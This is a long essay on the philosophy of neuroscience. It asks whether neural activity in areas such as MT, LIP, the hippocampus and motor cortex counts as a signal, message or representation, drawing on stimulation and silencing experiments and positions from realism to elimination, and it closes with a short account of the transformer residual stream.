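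Stimulation can also help show how later cells combine their inputs. Suppose the dots drift up while a current excites cells that prefer rightward motion. A decoder that averaged the two directions would output the diagonal, whereas one that followed the stronger activity would output up or right. Researchers could easily build either one. Salzman and Newsome tried a version of this experiment in 1994 with monkeys that could choose among eight directions, and the monkeys tended to choose one of the two directions rather than the average.

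### A vibration that never touched the skin

The MT experiments don't show whether the current changed what the monkeys saw or only where they were inclined to look. An experiment on touch is stronger evidence against the second possibility. For *Somatosensory discrimination based on cortical microstimulation* (1998), Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to indicate whether the second of two vibrations on a fingertip was faster or slower than the first. The researchers then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first area of the cortex that handles touch. The monkeys compared the frequency of the pulses with that of the first vibration about as well as they compared two real vibrations.

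Both frequencies changed from trial to trial. The right answer to 20 pulses a second was "faster" after a vibration of 12 cycles a second, but "slower" after a vibration of 30. A monkey that had merely learned to make a certain movement when it felt the current would therefore fail. The activity that the pulses caused had to combine with a memory of the vibration to produce the correct response. Lewis's test is whether the receiver weighs a signal against other things before acting, and by that test the activity was more like a report than a command.

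Many of the cells that Romo and colleagues stimulated fire in step with a regular vibration, so a researcher could decode its frequency from the timing of the spikes. But the monkeys did almost as well when the pulses came at irregular intervals, as long as the average number per second was the same. They therefore didn't need regular timing to make the comparison. It might still help with other tasks, or even with this one when the touch is faint.

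### Place cells on a virtual track

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, activated individual cells chosen by what they responded to, whereas an electrical current excites whatever lies close to the electrode. They trained mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait for three seconds in a reward zone on the track and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone, the trial ended and the screen went white. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

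In each session the researchers recorded about 600 neurons in the hippocampus, roughly a quarter of which were place cells. They picked out the cells that fired in the reward zone and those that fired near the start of the track. When the mouse reached the middle of the track, before the reward zone, they used a laser to activate the chosen cells for about a second, much as Steinberg and colleagues had done with dopamine neurons.

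On average, about 14 of the targeted place cells responded. When the researchers stimulated reward-zone cells, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, as if they had already reached the reward zone (p = 0.0098, from 12 sessions with 8 mice). The mice did not lick more when the researchers stimulated start-zone cells or cells that were not place cells. More cells responded in the non-place-cell condition than when place cells were targeted, so the licking was not simply an effect of extra excitation. The increase in licking was larger in sessions where more reward-zone cells responded, although the correlation was modest (R² = 0.34).

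The mice ran past the reward zone more often after the researchers activated start-zone cells than after they activated reward-zone cells. This would be consistent with the activity misleading the mice into "thinking" that they were still near the start. But mice normally run fast and seldom lick near the start, and they slow down and lick in the reward zone. The results could therefore be explained about as well if activating start-zone cells prompted the mice to keep running and activating reward-zone cells prompted them to stop and lick. An experimenter could test between these explanations by teaching the mice to do something different in the reward zone and checking whether stimulating the same reward-zone cells then produced the new behaviour.

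*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence against interpreting hippocampal activity as a command. The researchers connected rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual arena, and the rats learned to steer themselves to a goal, or to move an object there, by producing the activity associated with a distant place. Because the rats could use this activity for either task, it is not tied to one action. However, the researchers' computer turned the activity into movement. The experiment shows that rats can control the activity, but gives less evidence about how the rest of the brain responds to it.

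Robinson and colleagues raise a different problem with an earlier experiment on sleeping animals. Whenever a particular place cell fired, the experimenters stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres to produce a rewarding effect. After waking, the animals went more often to the place where that cell normally fires. But the experimenters used the cell's spikes only to trigger the stimulation and did not make the cell fire. The reward would therefore also have followed activity in any other cells that fired at the same time, and that activity, rather than the place cell's, might have led the animals there.

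### Precision that mice do not show

Cells can also carry information that an animal seems not to use. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice. Using activity from the primary visual cortex, a decoder could tell apart stimuli whose orientations differed by only 0.35 degrees. The smallest differences that mice detect in behavioural tests are almost 100 times larger.

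If many cells are equally informative and vary independently, the smallest difference a decoder can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cells. A decoder 100 times less precise would then need only a ten-thousandth of the cells, or 5 of the 50,000. Real cells are neither equally informative nor independent, so this rough calculation can't establish how many cells a mouse uses. Even so, most of the information about fine differences could disappear without making the mouse any worse at the task.

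Stringer and colleagues report that neither the properties of the stimuli nor the animals' arousal explained the gap. Variations in the primary visual cortex also did not explain why the mice's choices varied from trial to trial. They conclude that a mouse's perception is limited by how later areas decode the activity, not by noise in the visual cortex. However, the decoder's threshold is not a fixed property of the cortex. Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, says in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* that recording more neurons and using more stimuli makes it possible to measure finer differences.

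Other experiments suggest that mice can't always rely on such precision. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice reach their best performance on an orientation task in less than a tenth of a second. With stimuli at the threshold of perception, individual neurons in the visual cortex fired so rarely and unreliably that none reliably indicated orientation, though accuracy improved quickly when their responses were pooled. A fair comparison between a decoder and a mouse would therefore give both the same difficult stimuli and the same amount of time.

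Mice do use their visual cortex to detect coarse visual differences. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* describes a task that mice could not do properly without this area, in which they had to distinguish stripes at 90 degrees from stripes at 45. Much of the area's information about finer differences, however, seems to go unused. Similarly, the sensory neuron in Rathkopf's imaginary animal responded differently to dusk and darkness, but its motor neuron did not. Anyone who claims that the brain uses a cell's activity should therefore specify which differences in that activity it uses.

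In *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes* (2009), Adam Jacobs and colleagues investigated which features of the spikes leaving the retina an animal could be using, by looking for codes that performed worse than the animal. For a visual task that mice can do, they recorded the retinal output cells that the mice would rely on and analysed the spikes fired in the time a mouse would have to look at the stimulus. They then applied the best possible decoder to each candidate code. The decoder that used only the number of spikes did worse than the mice. No brain could get more out of the spike counts than that decoder, so the mice must have been using finer details of the spike trains.

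Comparing a decoder's performance with an animal's can rule out a code much more easily than it can show that the brain uses it. If the best decoder does worse than the animal, the animal must have some other source of information. If the decoder does better, as in the visual cortex, the animal may be using the code inefficiently or not using it at all.

### Silencing area LIP

Activity can predict a choice without being necessary for it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Leor Katz and colleagues compared MT with LIP, the later area that adds up MT activity in Shea's account. As monkeys watched the dots, LIP firing changed as it would if the cells were accumulating evidence, and it predicted the monkeys' choices well. MT activity predicted them only weakly. A researcher relying on decoding alone would have concluded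 that LIP mattered more for the choice.

Katz and colleagues then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the cells. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at judging the motion, but silencing LIP did not measurably change their performance. The LIP injections did affect where the monkeys looked in another task, in which they could choose either target, so the drug must have been working. The researchers also varied the stimuli and the layout of the targets, and still found no effect of silencing LIP on judgements of motion.

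LIP may still play a part in these judgements when it is working. In 2006 Timothy Hanks and colleagues found that stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and found clear biases in their decisions, but the biases faded while the cells were still silent. The researchers inferred that other areas had compensated, partly within a single session and partly over several.

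If silencing neural activity has no effect, the animal can manage without that activity, but it may have been using it until then. Suppose a second church in Boston also hung lanterns. If the first tower went dark, Revere could look at the second and still guard the right place, even if he had been relying on the first.

The rightward cell's spikes therefore affect the monkey's choices, but LIP is probably not their only important receiver. Shea's account is compatible with this because it bases content on how the whole system succeeds. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that MT sends a message *to LIP*, since the monkey seems to use the information from MT with or without LIP.

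### What stimulation leaves open

Stimulation experiments test the effects of activity that would not otherwise have occurred. An electric current makes many neighbouring cells fire together in a way that moving dots may never do, and it can also excite fibres that pass by the electrode. The brain might respond to this pattern even if it uses nothing like it in ordinary vision. Stimulating cells with lasers can reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. The place cells that Robinson and colleagues stimulated responded less strongly than they did when the mouse ran through the places where they normally fire, which makes the activity more realistic. But the laser probably also excited some cells outside the imaged layer.

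Brette's example of the office car park applies here too. A small change in MT might have a predictable effect, but a larger one might not, because other areas would start to adjust.

Even a clear effect on behaviour may not settle what the activity is about. The parietal cortex, which includes LIP, has cells whose firing varies with the number of items in a picture. When researchers silenced such cells with a drug, monkeys stopped responding to number, so the activity appears to be functional. But in one study of people, the number that a patch of parietal cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. In another, overlapping areas responded to both a numeral's value and its printed size. The activity might therefore concern number or some mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the answer could depend on the task, with cells tracking number specifically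 only when the animal needs it.

Stimulating MT cells, like the laser that made rats learn about a lamp, leaves open whether the activity describes something or directs the animal. The monkey would choose the rightward target more often whether the activity meant "the dots are drifting right", "the evidence favours right" or "look right". Experiments like Romo's are more informative because they require different responses to the same activity, depending on what else the animal knows.

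### Whether use is enough for representation

The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey think that such tests, even when they succeed, provide less than Pohl and colleagues claimed in 2024. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* (2026), Krakauer and Ramsey argue that positing neural representations doesn't explain or predict more than positing "causal mediators". A causal mediator is a state through which a cause produces its effect. If rightward motion makes certain MT cells fire, and their firing makes the monkey look right, a scientist can predict what stimulating the cells will do without saying that the firing represents anything.

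The pressure in a car's brake line scores high on all four dimensions, but few people would say that it represents the driver's foot. The pressure is sensitive to how hard the driver presses the pedal, and it is specific because it varies with little else. It is invariant to irrelevant details, such as the colour of the driver's shoes. It is also functional, because a mechanic who raised the pressure by hand would slow the wheels.

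The preprint *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* makes a related argument against the 2024 paper. It concludes that the evidence researchers commonly present for neural representations does not support them. It accepts that people have representations, but locates them at "higher levels of analysis" than neural states.

Pohl and colleagues claim less in the 2026 version of their paper, whether or not in response to this criticism. They describe the framework as a way of organising how neuroscientists study representation, and deny that it is meant to settle what a representation is. They also deny that any particular combination of scores is stronger evidence than another. But they still hold that the framework lets researchers determine when strong evidence for a representation has emerged. If the brakes pass every test, keeping that claim requires either adding a condition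 that excludes them or accepting that brake fluid represents something.

Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter would deny that a neural state is only a link in a causal chain. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, they argue that the effects of neural activity depend on its meaning, because later neurons respond in the same way to patterns that differ in their physical details. Romo's irregular pulses are a good example, since their effect depended on their number and hardly at all on their exact timing. But brass and steel keys of the same shape also open the same lock, and nobody needs to mention meaning to explain why. To show that neural activity has meaning, Mitchell and Potter need something that locks lack, perhaps a history in which the animal's success shaped how the later neurons respond.

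In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa defends a different route to representations, which starts from behaviour. Scientists often infer something they can't observe because it would explain what they can, and he argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did this in their work on how nerves produce spikes. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman inferred from how rats found their way through mazes that they had "cognitive maps". In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded the cells now called place cells. The case for a map in the hippocampus draws on both lines of work, so it is stronger than a correlation between firing and position alone. Aizawa admits, though, that nobody has yet explained how evidence from behaviour and evidence from single cells should fit together. A critic could also accept that the rat has a map but deny that any one cell represents a place on it.

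Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, one that depends, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" a state. This is close to Millikan's demand for a consumer, and some experiments partly meet it. The brake pressure has only one use, slowing the wheels, but in Romo's experiment the monkey's brain compared the activity in touch cortex with the memory of an earlier vibration, so the same activity could lead to either answer. Someone could still describe each step in terms of causal mediators, but they would also have to explain why the comparison came out right, either by saying that the two states stood for frequencies on the same scale or in some other way.

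The objection is weaker against the claim that the spikes are a signal, because a signal is a kind of causal mediator and stimulation helps show that the spikes play a causal role. Krakauer and Ramsey question whether the spikes are also a message or a report.

Krakauer would reserve the word "representation" for something much rarer than either. He thinks people need representations for deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining places that don't exist, but that most intelligent behaviour happens without them. His example is an arctic fox, which survives without worrying about what ice is. By that standard, a monkey that correctly compares a vibration with a train of electrical pulses may not be representing either one.

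## Literal claim, useful fiction or replaceable language

Two neuroscientists could agree about every experiment on MT and still disagree about whether the sentence "The rightward cell represents rightward motion" is literally true or a convenient summary of what the cell responds to and what it affects. Philosophers have worked out five main positions on such sentences. They mostly discuss the word "represent", but their positions apply to "message" and "report" too, because those words also imply that the firing has content.

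| Position | What it commits the scientist to |
|---|---|
| Realism | The firing really has a content, and the content helps explain why the monkey succeeds or fails |
| Deflationism | The firing and its effects are real, but the scientist assigns the content to suit what she wants to explain |
| Fictionalism | The sentence is literally false, but pretending that it is true is useful |
| Methodological nominalism | The sentence helps the scientist build a model of the brain, and she need not ask whether the cell has a special property of representing |
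| Elimination | The scientist should drop the sentence and describe only correlations, causes and effects |

### Whether content is part of the mechanism

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that realists consider mental representations genuine components of the mind, comparable to maps. Some realists argue that neuroscientists already observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, for instance when they stimulate area MT. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, answers that such experiments confirm that the activity exists, but not that it has a special property that makes it a representation. Someone who stubs a toe on a tree has good evidence that the tree exists, but learns nothing about whether all trees share a defining property. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, also challenges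 the argument from observation.

The frog is a harder case for realists, because supporters of teleosemantics still disagree about whether the response of its optic fibres is about flies, frog food or small dark moving things. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan adds a stranger candidate from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, "fly stage", meaning a brief slice of a fly's existence. A frog that detected fly stages would eat just as well. Egan argues that if facts about the frog do not determine a single content, something else must.

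Orlandi finds this unpersuasive, because our inability to say exactly what the animal's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. The same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and what its reading means depends on the system it belongs to. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all contents are equally acceptable, but it gives no way to choose between "fly" and "frog food". A realist could accept that the fibre's content is coarser than any English phrase. The fibre's response to a large pale leaf would then be false on every interpretation, while its response to a food pellet might be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

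Realists also deny that science has to wait for philosophers to settle the matter. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* compares representations with genes and species, which biologists use successfully while philosophers argue about what they are.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's position is deflationary because she accepts that the physical states scientists call representations exist but denies that content is essential to them. The states are vehicles, and they, not their content, have the causal effects. The content belongs to what she calls a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory.

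One of Egan's examples is reaching for an object, which requires the motor system to subtract one vector from another. Suppose a cup is 30 centimetres to the right of a person's chest and 40 in front of it, and the person's hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 25 in front. The hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward. A theory of the mechanism would specify the subtraction, the steps by which the brain performs it, and the states that correspond to its inputs and outputs. It would also include facts about the environment, such as which states normally occur when a cup is in a given place. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the hand reaches the cup. She considers the further claim that one of the states represents the cup's position to be a gloss on the theory.

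According to Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the gloss is still useful because it connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist set out to explain and lets her classify what the mechanism does as accurate or mistaken. It can also serve as a placeholder for an unfinished theory. On this view, it is no problem that what the frog sees can be described in more than one way. A scientist studying the frog's place in its environment may choose "fly", and one studying how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing".

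Mace and Roskies object in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that scientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning content to them. Researchers look for activity that correlates with some variable in the experiment, provisionally assume that the activity represents the variable, and then revise their ideas about the vehicle and its content together. They may replace a firing rate with spike timing, or a single cell with a population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content guides the search for the vehicles, putting it outside the theory is "just a verbal maneuver".

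In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that they have confused the experimental variable with content. The direction of the dots is a fact about the screen. An experimenter needs to know it to find the rightward cell, but she doesn't need to assume that the cell's firing is about it. An assumption that helped her find the cell also doesn't have to appear in the finished theory. This answer rebuts the charge that content is indispensable, but it is less successful at keeping the scientist's interests out of the theory, because many variables correlate with a cell's firing and the scientist must decide which are relevant. Egan concedes that relevance is partly pragmatic, but she denies that an explanation must mention content just because its target does.

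Egan's position also requires a fact about which function the brain computes, and Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubts that she has established one. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage counts as 1, but "or" if high voltage counts as 0. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, defends the broader thesis of *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that claims about both neural computation and neural representation rest on idealised models, whereas Egan maintains that some physical systems literally compute.

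William Ramsey complains that accounts like Egan's explain representation away, leaving only causal relays. Egan agrees that her account appears to do this, but she doesn't consider it a fault. Biochemistry explains life without appealing to a vital force, and she expects a successful explanation of representation to stop appealing to representation at some point. On Egan's view, the rightward cell's response to leftward motion is false only relative to a gloss, so a neuroscientist could not treat "The cell made a false report" as a discovery about the cell alone.

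### Pretending and modelling

A fictionalist regards neural representations as a convenient fiction, like the picture of subatomic particles as tiny planets. Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) explores this position without endorsing it. Fictionalism would let scientists keep a useful way of talking without having to explain how cells acquire content. But Sprevak objects that fictionalism still needs that explanation, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science uses representations to explain.

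The rightward cell illustrates both problems. Within the fiction, the correct content for its firing is "rightward motion" and not "leftward motion", so something about the real cell must make that so. A fictional content also can't make a real monkey look to the right, just as Sherlock Holmes can't solve a real crime. A fictionalist could reply that the spikes make the monkey look right, and that scientists use the fiction only to keep track of what the spikes do. That answers the second problem by bringing fictionalism close to Egan's view, though she rejects the fictionalist label because the vehicles in her account are real causes.

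Richmond thinks philosophers should ask what the word "representation" helps scientists do, instead of asking how explanations that mention representation work and assuming that they must first define it. His answer is that the word lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another.

He illustrates this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the positions of the sun and moon. Researchers say that a pin and slot in its gears represent the uneven motion of the moon. Thinking of the gears this way lets them use what they know about the moon to work out what the gears must do. Neuroscientists similarly use the environment as a model of the brain. Suppose a mouse walks three metres east and four metres north, then runs straight home. From the geometry of the journey, a researcher can calculate the distance home, which is five metres, and how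 far west of south the mouse must head. The researcher can then look for processes in the brain that go through corresponding steps. If the mouse takes a wrong turn, researchers who call its brain state a misrepresentation are marking a departure from the model, which they may study or set aside.

Neuroscientists argue about what a brain area represents, for example whether the fusiform face area represents only faces, and they seem to assume there is a fact to discover. Richmond replies that they are really arguing about which tasks the area contributes to and which features of the environment provide the best model of it. A realist can ask why such models succeed. Richmond answers that evolution and design sometimes build the structure of an environment into a system, though not always, and that other systems may fit such models too. A supporter of teleosemantics would say nearly the same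 thing, but would use the word "content". The two still disagree about error. A teleosemanticist thinks a burst of spikes can be false regardless of what anyone wants to model. Richmond thinks that whether it counts as a misrepresentation depends on what the scientist is trying to explain.

Elimination goes further and removes the word. Hutto and Myin, for example, recommend giving up content in explanations of basic cognition. The most difficult cases for this position are abilities that philosophers call "representation-hungry", such as planning a route or imagining something that doesn't exist, because there is nothing in front of the animal for its brain activity to correlate with. An eliminativist can say that past experience shaped the activity, and that similar activity normally occurs when the animal is in a particular part of the maze. That description may support the same predictions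 as "The activity represents the left-hand path", but it is much longer. Length matters in this field because, as Chirimuuta (2024) stresses in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, the brain is so complex that scientists are under pressure to find methods and models that drastically simplify it.

### One word for several claims

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing uses of "representation" by four features, without choosing a definition. The features are whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the animal's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can have some of these features without the others. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is of no use to a rat looking for the exit, but it becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. The retina's output carries useful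 information about which object an animal is looking at, but in a format that later areas have to transform before a simple decoder can extract it.

Baker and colleagues arrange these uses in three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. At Level 3, the system must use the state, and their example is MT, where stimulation changes a monkey's judgements. They don't rank Level 3 above the others. A person who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it has a state that affects little of what she does now but may help her learn the language later. This state fits Level 2 more easily than Level 3.

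The levels also differ in how they handle mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that reverse the visual image will reach to the wrong side of a cup. The visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so Level 1 gives no reason to say it misrepresents anything. At Level 3, a researcher can trace the mistaken reach to a state that later processes used wrongly.

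At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some people published one level below the level at which they thought (Level 2 instead of 3, or Level 1 instead of 2), but nobody published at a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the habit, common in the MT literature, of reporting a tuning curve in words that imply a reader.

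Baker and colleagues think there are so many ways to be a representation that the question of which states *really* are representations loses its force. Realists can still ask whether the brain has the structure that a claim at a given level attributes to it. Their approach is a sensible way to end arguments between people who mean different things by "representation", but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't determine content. A frog may snap because of a stroke or because an experimenter has stimulated exactly the neurons that a worm would excite. Only the second disturbance seems to cause the snap by way of content about a worm.

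Favela and Machery, whose survey found the concept unclear, mention the possibility of keeping it anyway. "Gene" is also imprecise, and its imprecision helps researchers in different disciplines use it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think this benefit doesn't by itself justify ambiguity, because nobody has shown when it outweighs the harm. They argue that nobody can remove the ambiguity until scientists know what explanations of abilities such as perception and memory will look like. The relevant neural property could be the activity of single cells, a feature of a network or a process that unfolds over time. Researchers also don't know which features of the environment will matter, or exactly how to define memory or decision-making.

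Their example is the light people see when they press on their closed eyes. The pressure makes cells in the retina fire, so those cells respond to touch as well as to light. Scientists say the cells represent light because they want to explain vision, and that choice depends on having some idea of what the cells contribute to. Where no one knows what cells contribute to, a definition would only seem precise.

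A reader of their summary asked how scientists will recognise success if they can't say what they are looking for, and thought the problem was worse than imprecision because no number of correlations could establish what a cell's firing means. Part of the answer to the question is that researchers can tell whether an explanation predicts the effects of a new experiment before they agree on what to call its parts. The objection to correlations is strong if they are the only evidence, but functions and downstream use also bear on meaning. Scientists who don't yet know the final explanation should still be precise about their present evidence. They can already state whether they have shown that activity carries information or that the animal uses it, and Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa agree that researchers should avoid needless ambiguity.

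### Two descriptions of a reaching arm

Motor cortex, the part of the cortex most directly involved in controlling movement, is a good test of whether the choice matters, because some neuroscientists there have tried to do without representations. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from monkeys that moved a handle from a central point in one of eight directions. Of the 323 cells they studied in detail, 241 fired at rates that varied in an orderly way with the direction of movement. For most of those cells the rate roughly followed a cosine:

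rate = b + c · cos(θ − θₚ)

where θ is the direction of movement, θₚ the cell's preferred direction, b its average rate and c the strength of its tuning. No single cell is precise, so Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner combined them in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction* (1986). Each cell contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length that depends on how far its firing is above or below average. The sum of the arrows is the population vector.

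Suppose there are four cells, with b = 20 and c = 15, and the hand moves to the right at 30 degrees above the horizontal.

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 13 to the right |
| Up | 27.5 | 7.5 upwards |
| Left | 7 | −13 to the left, which is 13 to the right |
| Down | 12.5 | −7.5 downwards, which is 7.5 upwards |

The arrows add up to 26 to the right and 15 upwards, which is an angle of 30 degrees. The method depends on an even spread of preferred directions. With a second cell that prefers right, the total would be 39 to the right and 15 upwards, and the estimate would drop to 21 degrees.

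In 1989 Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a monkey to move its hand at a right angle to the direction of a light. Before the hand moved, the population vector started near the direction of the light and gradually turned towards the direction of the movement. A natural description is that the cells represented a planned direction as it changed. In 2008 Meel Velliste and colleagues reported that monkeys had fed themselves with a robotic arm controlled by a version of the population vector. A computer used the decoded direction, so the experiment shows that the information was usable, but not that the monkey's muscles ordinarily depend on it in that form.

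Cosine tuning can also arise without a code for direction, as Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out in 1988. When the hand moves at speed v in direction θ, a muscle that pulls it to the right shortens at a rate roughly proportional to v · cos θ. A cell whose firing followed this rate would therefore have the same kind of tuning curve as a cell that encoded direction.

Mark Churchland and colleagues changed the question in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012). Rather than ask which feature of the movement each cell followed, they asked how the pattern of activity at one moment led to the pattern at the next. They found that while a monkey reached, the activity of the whole population went through a brief rotation. Let x and y be the strengths of two patterns of activity across the cells. The simplest equations for a rotation are

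dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

where ω sets the speed. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y rises to 1 after a quarter of a turn and returns to 0 after half a turn. A muscle whose force followed y would contract and relax. If x started at 2, the contraction would have the same timing but twice the force. On this view, preparing a movement means setting the starting point, and the network then produces the rest. The equations contain no term for the direction of the hand.

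The two descriptions predict different things about individual cells. Suppose one cell's firing follows x, which starts at 1 for a rightward reach and −1 for a leftward reach. The cell fires more for rightward reaches while the monkey prepares, but more for leftward reaches half a turn later.

| | Cells encode direction | Cells form a dynamical system |
|---|---|---|
| A cell's preferred direction from preparation to movement | Should stay much the same | Can reverse |
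| What determines the next pattern of activity | The direction the hand should take next | Mainly the present pattern, along with any input |
| Producing the same patterns in reverse order | Possible if the animal can intend the directions in reverse | Difficult or impossible |

On the first prediction, Churchland and colleagues had reported in 2010 that a cell's preferred direction during preparation was a poor guide to its preferred direction during movement. The rotation itself was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) found that simulated cells tuned to the hand's velocity, with different delays, also produced rotations. But when they shuffled the data from different reaches while keeping the overall relations between cells, the rotations in the simulated cells survived, whereas those in real motor cortex depended on the original arrangement, as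 the dynamical account predicted.

Emily Oby and colleagues tested the third prediction in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). Monkeys moved a cursor with activity in their motor cortex. The researchers identified the sequences of patterns that the activity naturally followed, then set a task that required the monkeys to produce those sequences in reverse. The monkeys could not do it. This is strong evidence that the network constrains the order of its own activity. The activity could still carry information about direction, since the monkeys could steer the cursor with it.

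In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues found that when they disrupted the input from the thalamus to motor cortex in mice, the pattern of cortical activity broke down and the mice could not reach normally. A purely autonomous system would have carried on from its starting point, so the evidence better supports describing motor cortex as a dynamical system that needs continuing input.

Richmond uses this dispute to support his own approach. He notes that the scientists are debating whether models based on tuned neurons or models of changing population activity explain movement better, not how to define representation. He is right about the experiments. The choice between direction codes and dynamics affects what researchers should expect to record, but none of the experiments would have needed a different design if the researchers had held another view of content. A realist could accept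 Oby's result and look for a different content, perhaps a command. Egan could change the gloss, and an eliminativist could leave it out. The choice among these philosophical positions affects what researchers may claim about the recordings afterwards.

### Activity that cancels out

We can combine the two descriptions of motor cortex by asking which parts of its activity reach a receiver. Many motor cortex cells fire strongly while a monkey prepares to reach but keeps its arm still. *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), by Matthew Kaufman and colleagues, explains how this is possible. If a muscle responds to a weighted sum of many cells' activity, the sum can stay the same when some cells fire more and others fire less.

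Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates, and a brain area responds to the difference between them.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Sum, for the muscle | Difference, for the other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Preparing | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Moving | 45 | 25 | 70 | 20 |

Preparation changes both cells but has no effect on the muscle. Kaufman and colleagues call such patterns "output-null" and the patterns that do affect the muscles "output-potent". They used recordings made during movement to estimate how neural activity related to muscle activity. When they applied this relation to the preparatory period, most of the changes in neural activity cancelled out. They found evidence of a similar arrangement between premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and primary motor cortex. The estimates assume that the muscles respond to something like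 a weighted sum of neural activity, and they cover only the muscles recorded.

In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (2019), João Semedo and colleagues looked for selective communication between visual areas. They recorded simultaneously from the primary visual cortex and the next area, V2, in anaesthetised macaques. With the stimulus held constant, trial-to-trial variation in V2 was related to only a few patterns of activity in the primary visual cortex. These patterns, which they called the communication subspace, were not the ones that varied most. More patterns were useful for predicting the activity of one group of cells in the primary visual cortex from another group there.

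The result suggests that other areas may not respond to the strongest pattern that researchers can decode from an area. It is still a correlation, and a third area could be influencing the two that were studied. To show that the patterns in the subspace are signals, researchers would have to change them without changing the other patterns and see whether V2 responded.

In motor cortex, a network can produce its activity by rotating through a sequence of patterns while the muscles respond to only some of them, called output-potent patterns. Michaels and colleagues also trained an artificial network that showed both rotations and cells tuned to movement. Tuning and dynamics can therefore be two features of one system, but neither shows what the system sends. A researcher who claims that motor cortex sends the muscles a command would need to examine the output-potent patterns. During preparation,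 a cell could be sharply tuned to direction but not yet contribute to such a command, because other cells cancel its effect.

Some defenders of representation now also look beyond single neurons. In a 2026 collection that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan argue that claims about neural representation are claims about "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole organism. These could take many physical forms, and what an isolated neuron responds to may be largely irrelevant to some of them. The rotation in motor cortex might be one such structure. But if a structure counts as a representation just because it governs a reach, a supporter of dynamical systems can call it a representation without changing the model. To disagree about more than vocabulary, the two sides would need to find a reach that goes wrong because the structure misrepresents something,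 not just because it produces the wrong forces.

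## Signals inside artificial neural networks

Neuroscientists often don't know which cells receive a given pattern of activity, but researchers who study an artificial neural network can look up every connection and every number that passes along it. They also describe their findings in terms of signals and messages, so the four claims about the rightward cell have counterparts in artificial networks.

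### A running sum that every layer reads

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these lists. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of artificial neurons then processes each list separately.

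A layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. After L layers, the list for a token is

h = x + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

where x is the token's initial list and each Δ is what one layer added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Suppose it is (1, 0, 2) for the word "keys" and a layer "writes" to it by adding (0, 3, 0), which makes (1, 3, 2). A later layer "reads" the stream by multiplying the numbers by weights and adding up the results. With weights (0, 1, 0) it gets 3. A layer with weights (1, 0, 0) gets 1 whether or not the earlier layer added anything, much as a muscle does not respond to motor cortex activity that cancels out.

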